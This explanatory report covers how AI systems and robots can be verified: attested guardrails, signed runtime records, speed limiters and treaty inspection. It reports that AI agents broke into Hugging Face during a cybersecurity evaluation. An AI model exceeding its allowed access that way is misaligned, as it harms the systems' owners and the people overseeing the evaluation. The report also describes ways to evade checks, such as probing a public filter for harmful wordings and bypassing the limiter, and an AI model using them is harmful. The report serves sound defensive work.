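A developer who can't show how a model performs may still be able to show that a safeguard was switched on. Proof-of-Guardrail is designed for this purpose. It attests a public safety filter but not the private agent behind it.

Jin and colleagues found that running inside the TEE made the filters and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Signing a proof took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The server cost 18.5 times as much as one that would suffice without a TEE, but still only 19 cents an hour.

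The delay matters more for a robot than for a chatbot. A model that chooses ten actions a second has 100 milliseconds for each, and the signature alone would use almost all of that. The content filter took 547 milliseconds, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels more than half a metre in that time. Such a filter could check the plan for a whole delivery but would be too slow to check each movement.

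In these experiments, the program in the TEE used outside services for all its language model calls, including those for the content filter. The proof therefore covers the program that called the filter model, but not that model's weights. A customer who wants to know which model the filter used would need evidence from the service that runs it.

Jin and colleagues warn that a valid proof does not guarantee a harmless message. The filter missed some unsafe messages, and 41% of those it flagged were harmless. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can also test wordings on a copy until a harmful one gets through. They give the example of a financial-news agent that presents a valid proof along with misleading advice. Users should therefore insist on filters that independent researchers have tested, though even a well-tested filter can miss unsafe messages.

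TRACE, OPAQUE's specification for runtime evidence, records what an agent did, not whether those actions were safe. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a TRACE record links the computing environment, the software, the policies in force, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent used, and hardware-backed signatures protect the record from alteration. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute supported the work, and the Linux Foundation announced in August 2026 that it would govern the specification.

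TRACE's software library had almost 135,000 downloads within ten weeks of its introduction. This shows some interest, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the count doesn't show how many organizations use TRACE.

OPAQUE's chief executive says that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did." This claim is too strong for a robot. The record will contain an entry if the model opens a warehouse door through a tool that TRACE covers, but not if someone sends the motors a command from a laptop. OPAQUE is more convincing when it argues that a written policy doesn't prove which controls were in force. It cites the recent break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity evaluation. Signed records could help investigators of such an incident, but they don't stop an agent by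 themselves.

### A speed limiter between the model and the motors

The customer can rely less on tests of the model if something simpler limits what the model can do. Suppose the model's commands reach the robot's motors only through a separate limiter board, which has its own distance sensor and signing key. The board caps the robot's speed at 1 metre per second and the force of its motors, and brakes if the sensor detects anything within 1.5 metres ahead.

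The robot's stopping distance is

v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. With v = 1 m/s, t = 0.1 s and a = 2 m/s², the robot stops within 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 metres, which takes 0.6 seconds. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 0.96 metres in that time. Together they use up 1.31 of the 1.5 metres, so the robot is standing still before they meet, whatever commands the model sends. Without the cap, a robot moving at 5 metres per second would need 6.75 metres to stop.

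But if a person steps out from behind a shelf only 0.3 metres ahead, the robot travels 0.1 metres before braking and still hits the person at about 0.45 metres per second. The limiter can't prevent this collision, but it reduces the kinetic energy of a 200-kilogram robot from 100 joules to 20.

| Possible harm | Does the limiter bound it? |
|---|---|
| Driving into a person in plain view | Yes, if the sensor detects the person |
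| Hitting someone who steps out at close range | Partly: the collision is slower |
| Pressing someone against a wall | Partly: the force has an upper limit |
| Driving into a closed area | Only if the limiter has a reliable source for the robot's position |
| Dropping a load from a height | No, unless the arm's commands also pass through the limiter |
| Blocking a fire exit | No: standing still breaks none of its rules |
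| Putting the wrong chemical on a shelf | No |
| Opening a door for an intruder | No |

The table lists the harms for which the customer still has to rely on tests of the model. The manufacturer can prove that the limiter's small program enforces the speed cap for every possible command, so tests of the cap don't have to cover every situation in the warehouse. The gate should then request a signed report from the limiter itself, and a RATA circuit would cover the time between reports.

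The motors must accept only commands that the limiter has authenticated with a secret key. Otherwise, a laptop plugged into the cable could bypass the limiter. The customer still needs seals and inspections to guard against an operator who opens the case.

Attestation can't detect a change in the floor. If a spill halves the robot's deceleration to 1 m/s², it needs 0.6 metres and 1.1 seconds to stop, and the approaching person covers 1.76 metres in that time. They would collide even though every report is valid. A speed cap of 0.5 metres per second would prevent the collision, so whoever sets the limits should assume the worst floor in the building.

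### Choosing between TEEs and zero-knowledge proofs

Researchers disagree about which technology should support this kind of evidence. Imamura favours TEEs because existing analysis tools run in them almost unchanged and slow down by a roughly constant factor. The computing resources needed for a zero-knowledge proof grow with the computation being proved, which makes such proofs impractical for compiling a large program or running a long fuzzing campaign.

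Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, also consider proofs too slow, citing up to 15 minutes of overhead for one token from a 13-billion-parameter model, but they doubt that TEEs can hold the largest models. In their system, AFTUNE, the provider runs the model on ordinary hardware, and a TEE later checks a sample of the work by recalculating only the groups of layers that the customer picks. AFTUNE also covers fine-tuning, so a manufacturer could use it as evidence that a new adapter came from the agreed training data.

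Scaramuzza and colleagues see reliance on trusted hardware as the greater weakness. One flaw in a TEE can both expose the secrets and invalidate the results, whereas an auditor can check an archived zero-knowledge proof months later without trusting a chip maker. In exchange, they accept much slower computation. Their proofs for small models took about 100,000 times as long as running the model, compared with published figures of 1.05 to 2.13 times for TEEs.

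Some of these objections are now weaker. FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 times is far below the thousands that Jin, Zhang and colleagues cite, and the limits on TEE memory matter little for a 14 GB model. The risk of physical attack depends on who houses the machine. Imamura accepts that attacks such as TEE.fail make it unwise to let an interested party host the TEE, and proposes that a neutral cloud provider host it instead.

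Release tests can run anywhere, so it is practical to use a neutral host for them, but not for a robot in the operator's own warehouse. For the fleet, the tests are better run in a TEE in a neutral data centre because it keeps both the weights and the scenes secret.

### What regulators and treaty inspectors could use

In May 2026 FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop for over 100 researchers and engineers on how outsiders can verify claims about AI systems. According to the organizers' account, *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods. It is also commercially useful, because developers want to detect tampering by their own staff. Many of the other approaches to verification are not ready for large-scale use.

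Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, is more cautious. He rates 20 ways to oversee models in use, based on the products of four large providers. Five of the ratings concern the methods described here:

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Developers' own reports of test results | In use now |
| TEE attestation of a running model | About 2 to 3 years away |
| Signed certificate for each output | About 5 to 10 years away |
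| Zero-knowledge proof of an output | About 5 to 10 years away |
| Cryptographically attested test results | About 5 to 10 years away |

Ansari argues that TEE attestation is waiting on providers' product decisions, since the technology already exists. None of the evaluation services he examined cryptographically signs its results. His rating for zero-knowledge proofs already looks pessimistic, because Anthropic released FlashProve less than two months after he published the paper. However, FlashProve is a research prototype and still far from a supported product.

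The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The ratings apply to cloud services, so a regulator should not assume they hold for a robot that runs its own model.

Ansari rates 17 of the 20 methods as inadequate against a powerful state that operates the machines itself, and the other three, including TEE attestation, as only partly effective. The workshop's organizers also doubt that reports from trusted hardware are enough when an adversary with a state's resources controls the data centre, and they suggest adding outside measurements such as power use.

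*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, reaches a similar conclusion for treaties on large-scale AI. It describes three technical approaches (security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, and sensors that measure power use) and three that rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services). States could probably get around the technical approaches until research makes substantial progress. The others need less preparation, but nobody can be sure how well they would work.

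Baker and colleagues also distinguish checking the computing that a state declares from finding what it hides. In the warehouse, likewise, all 10,000 enrolled robots could pass every check while the operator runs an unenrolled one with no speed limit. Attestation can't detect a machine that never reports, so someone has to walk through the warehouse and compare the robots there with the list of enrolled robots.
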